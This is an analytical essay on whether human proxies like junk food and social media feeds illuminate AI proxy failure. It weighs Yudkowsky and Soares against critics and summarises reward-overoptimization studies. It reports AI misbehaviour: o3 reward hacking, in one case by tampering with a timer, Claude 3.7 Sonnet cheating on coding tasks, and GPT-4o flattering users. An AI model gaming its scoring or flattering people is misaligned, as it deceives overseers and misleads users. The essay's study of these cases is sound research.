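Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, use junk food to help explain why. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that human ancestors had to eat long before anyone understood nutrition, so natural selection gave them a taste for sweetness as a proxy, or stand-in, for nutrition. They expect training to give AI systems similar proxies, which would match what the developers want during training but stop matching it once the systems have more power and options.

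Disputes about food and phones can test only part of this argument. It is a version of the proxy-failure view, which has a modest reading and a severe one. The modest reading, that a proxy sometimes diverges from its goal, does not depend on those disputes. For example, natural selection favored a desire for sex because it led to children, and many people now have sex while trying not to have children.

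The severe reading, that strong optimization of a proxy typically ruins the goal, depends on how much harm people have suffered. The average effects of social media are small, and most people who become addicted to a drug eventually recover. Food supports the severe reading better, because ultra-processed products make up more than half of the American diet and people eat more when offered them. But the answer also depends on whose goal is meant. Snacks can seriously damage health, while the record on reproduction is mixed, since there are more than eight billion people but birth rates in many countries are too low to keep the population steady.

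Hall's food trials suggest that people overeat more because of energy density than taste. This casts doubt on a detail of the argument by Yudkowsky and Soares, who write that the tastiest things people could eat are now "actively unhealthy". The modest reading still holds, because people's appetites in the trials didn't match what was healthy for them. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede in a footnote that knowing about nutrition sometimes changes what people eat.

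### Ice cream as ordinary learning

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, objected in 2023 that a taste for ice cream is not a failure of training. When a person eats ice cream, inborn circuits that respond to sugar and fat produce a reward, which makes the person more likely to seek out ice cream again. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats whatever earned a reward. The phone buzz in the earlier dopamine example gained its value in the same way.

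Pope argues that evolution shaped the reward circuits but could not intervene during anyone's lifetime to correct what they rewarded. AI developers, by contrast, can choose both the training data and the rewards. He concludes that the way to prevent the AI equivalent of ice cream is to avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions.

Critics reply that this only moves the problem, because developers tend to reward what they can measure, such as a user's approval. If users approve of something that doesn't benefit them, developers will reward bad actions without noticing. Pope accepts that this is hard to avoid, because developers often use learned reward functions that nobody fully understands.

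I think both points hold, and together they narrow what the example can show.

If Pope is right, ice cream is poor evidence that an AI will acquire hidden goals that appear only after training. It is still a good example of a badly chosen reward, and snacks and feeds fit that part of the AI argument best.

### Bear fat, honey and salt

Yudkowsky also uses ice cream to argue that nobody can predict what a trained mind will want. He says aliens who knew that human ancestors had evolved to seek sugar, fat and salt might expect people to love raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and would not think of ice cream.

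In November 2025 a blogger tested this by serving rendered bear fat with honey and salt to about ten people at a writing residency. The six who filled in a survey gave bear fat and ice cream the same average score, 8.5 out of 10. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred bear fat and one rated them equally.

This is not a rigorous trial, since the tasters had volunteered to eat bear fat and rated ice cream from memory, and novelty may have raised the dish's ratings. Yudkowsky answered that the dish is not a popular treat in supermarkets. He is right, but bears are much harder to farm than cows, so its absence from shops is weak evidence about human taste. The aliens' guess about what people would enjoy was apparently quite good. They would also have needed to know about dairy farming and freezers to predict what people would mass-produce.

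In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) thinks we can probably learn something about later wants from past selection or training. Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of Hanson's review, explains why a taste for ice cream was predictable. An animal with limited brainpower detects food by checking a few features, so anything with those features will appeal to it, whether or not it is good food. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, replied that this explanation works for ice cream but not for chess, poetry or monasticism. Developers might therefore foresee simpler failures, such as an AI that flatters people, and still miss stranger ones.

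Hanson's main objection is that anyone who thinks selection and training leave a mind's later wants unknowable would also have to fear human descendants, whose values will change with their culture. Some people told Hanson that AI will change faster, or that human desires are less pliable. He thinks culture also changes quickly and makes people very pliable. A better answer is that future people will at least inherit human brains and grow up among humans. But that answer assumes we can learn something about a mind's later wants from how it developed, which is Hanson's point.

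### The genome and the network

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticize the comparison between evolution and gradient descent, the method that trains most AI systems by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers, or parameters. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. They consider gradient descent closer to learning in a human brain, where upbringing predicts values fairly well. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

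In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but think it makes matters worse. The human genome has about 3 billion bases at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes in total. With so little room, they argue, selection could not encode a complete guide to faking friendship, and genuine friendliness was a simpler way to make people seem like good friends. Gradient descent can store a vast number of separate patterns, so an AI could learn to sound friendly in every situation its developers test without caring about anyone.

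The same fact therefore supports opposite conclusions, and researchers cannot settle which is right by studying snacks or phones. They would have to study AI systems to find out whether training tends to produce a few general motives or many separate habits.

Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no testable predictions about existing AI. The supplements list real incidents, including flattery by ChatGPT and cheating on coding tasks by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human failings, not signs of an alien mind, but that distinction hardly matters for proxy failure. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Barnett and his co-authors founded an AI company and Yudkowsky and Soares are selling a book.

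### Breeding dogs

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for AI development than natural selection, because breeders, like AI developers, choose what to select for. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he imagines breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction. He thinks they would probably have both traits across the current range of human behavior. If the friendliest and smartest of them ran the program carefully, the program might break down only at abilities far beyond those of humans today.

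*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* uses dogs to develop the idea. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of a stress hormone, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. According to the essay, a very intelligent dog might still want a world that suits dogs, with ideal owners in place of real people.

Dog breeding also provides examples of proxy failure. Breeders selected bulldogs and pugs for flat faces without checking how well they breathed, and produced animals that struggle to breathe. This fits the modest reading and partly supports the severe one, although most dogs are still healthy enough to be good pets.

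Although Christiano criticizes the evolution analogy, he says there is probably no reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to "optimize as hard as possible". He is more hopeful about rewards that become smarter as the AI does.

### Companies and training runs

The evidence from humans mostly shows what happens when companies optimize for sales or attention. A training process differs from a company in ways that affect how far it can optimize a proxy. The comparison below considers training against a reward model, a second AI system that learns to predict how people would rate an answer.

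| | A company selling to people | Training against a fixed reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | Perhaps thousands of product versions, each taking days or more | Millions of scored answers |
| Response to exploitation | Customers can learn, complain or leave | The reward model keeps giving the same scores |
| Outside limits | Competitors, regulators and courts | Developers who notice and intervene |

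These limits do restrain companies, but slowly. Cigarette makers kept most of their customers for decades after researchers showed the danger, and Meta agreed to change Instagram for teenagers only after years of complaints. Competition can also make things worse if the company that exploits customers more effectively wins the market.

The contrast is less sharp than the table suggests, because AI developers are companies too. Their users can leave, and developers can collect new ratings and retrain the reward model. But that correction comes from outside the training run, and until someone makes it, the AI can exploit a flaw in the reward model.

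### When more optimization makes things worse

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of optimizing a language model against a flawed reward model. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized the language model against a smaller reward model, its score from the large one rose at first and then fell.

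The simplest way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one that the imitation scores highest. For this method, their results fitted the curve

true score = αd − βd², where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, α is the initial benefit and β reflects the flaws in the proxy. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2.

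| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, using the proxy to choose from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 1,400, but still a much better one than taking the first answer. The curve would eventually fall below zero, but only with an astronomical number of answers. Other training methods can move a model much further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models and more training data made the decline smaller.

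Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how often such a decline occurs. They trained simple agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. For each world they made up a true reward and a series of proxies that resembled it less and less. They measured the loss as

drop = best true reward reached during optimization − true reward at full optimization

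A drop in the true reward, of any size, occurred in 19.3% of 30,400 results. Karwowski and colleagues call the effect common but not universal, and they explain it geometrically. If the proxy and the true reward point in broadly similar directions, early progress improves both. Once the agent reaches the limit of what its environment allows, it can gain more on the proxy only by moving along that limit, which may take it away from the true goal. They also devised a rule for stopping before that happens.

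A rate of one in five is too low to support the word "typically" in the severe reading. But the rate depends on how the researchers constructed the proxies, so it is not the probability that a real AI system will fail. Agents on a small grid also can't invent new ways to cheat.

Larger AI systems can get high scores in ways their designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. In June 2025, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 did this in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, in one case by tampering with the timer that measured its program's speed. On a broader set of tasks, the rate was below 1%. METR suggested that one reason for the gap was that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. Snack makers cannot inspect a customer's appetite in this way.

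### Feeds and flattery

Social media feeds are a useful intermediate case because a company runs them but a machine-learning system chooses the posts. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for users with those they would have seen in chronological order. The political posts that the ranking chose were angrier and more hostile to the other side. Users said they did not prefer these political posts, but they slightly preferred the ranked posts overall.

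A chatbot failed in a similar way in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model began to praise users extravagantly, even for bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Its tests before release had looked good, although some testers felt the model's manner was slightly off.

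Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI systems are learning to do whatever earns a thumbs-up instead of what is good for the user, and the GPT-4o episode is a clear example. The episode also supports Barnett and colleagues, who argue that developers make AI safer by releasing it, observing problems and fixing them. The fix came quickly because the flattery was blatant. Users have less reason to complain about milder flattery that they enjoy, much as Hall's participants had no particular reason to notice an extra 508 calories a day.

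### Whether companies were too weak a test

If companies have been weak optimizers, the small average harms of social media give skeptics little reason to feel reassured about AI. On a curve like Gao's, the companies might have stopped where the true score was still rising, so their record would be little evidence of what happens under stronger optimization.

AI can already outdo paid professionals at persuading people in written conversation. The June 2026 preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). In other studies in the preprint, AI also beat elite debaters and competed with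 canvassers to raise real money for charity.

A persuasive system may raise money for a charity that uses it well, so persuasiveness alone is not proxy failure. But a company that rewarded such a system for sales or time spent could pursue that proxy more effectively than with any recipe or notification. The experiments used text conversations with volunteers. Outside a study, people can close the window, though a system rewarded for keeping them talking would learn to make that less likely.

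Mild average harms from commercial products are weaker evidence against the severe reading of AI if companies optimize much less strongly than AI training does. Suppose someone gives the severe reading a 50% chance of being true of AI and thinks such mild harms would be 80% likely if it were false. If companies optimize about as strongly as AI training does, mild harms might be only 10% likely if the severe reading were true. By Bayes' rule, observing them would then cut its probability from 50% to 11%. If companies optimize much less strongly, mild harms might be 60% likely even if the severe reading were true, and its probability would fall only to 43%. These numbers are invented. Researchers could get a better estimate by randomly assigning people to versions of the same feed or chatbot that differ only in how strongly the developers optimized them for engagement, and measuring whether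 well-being falls as optimization increases.
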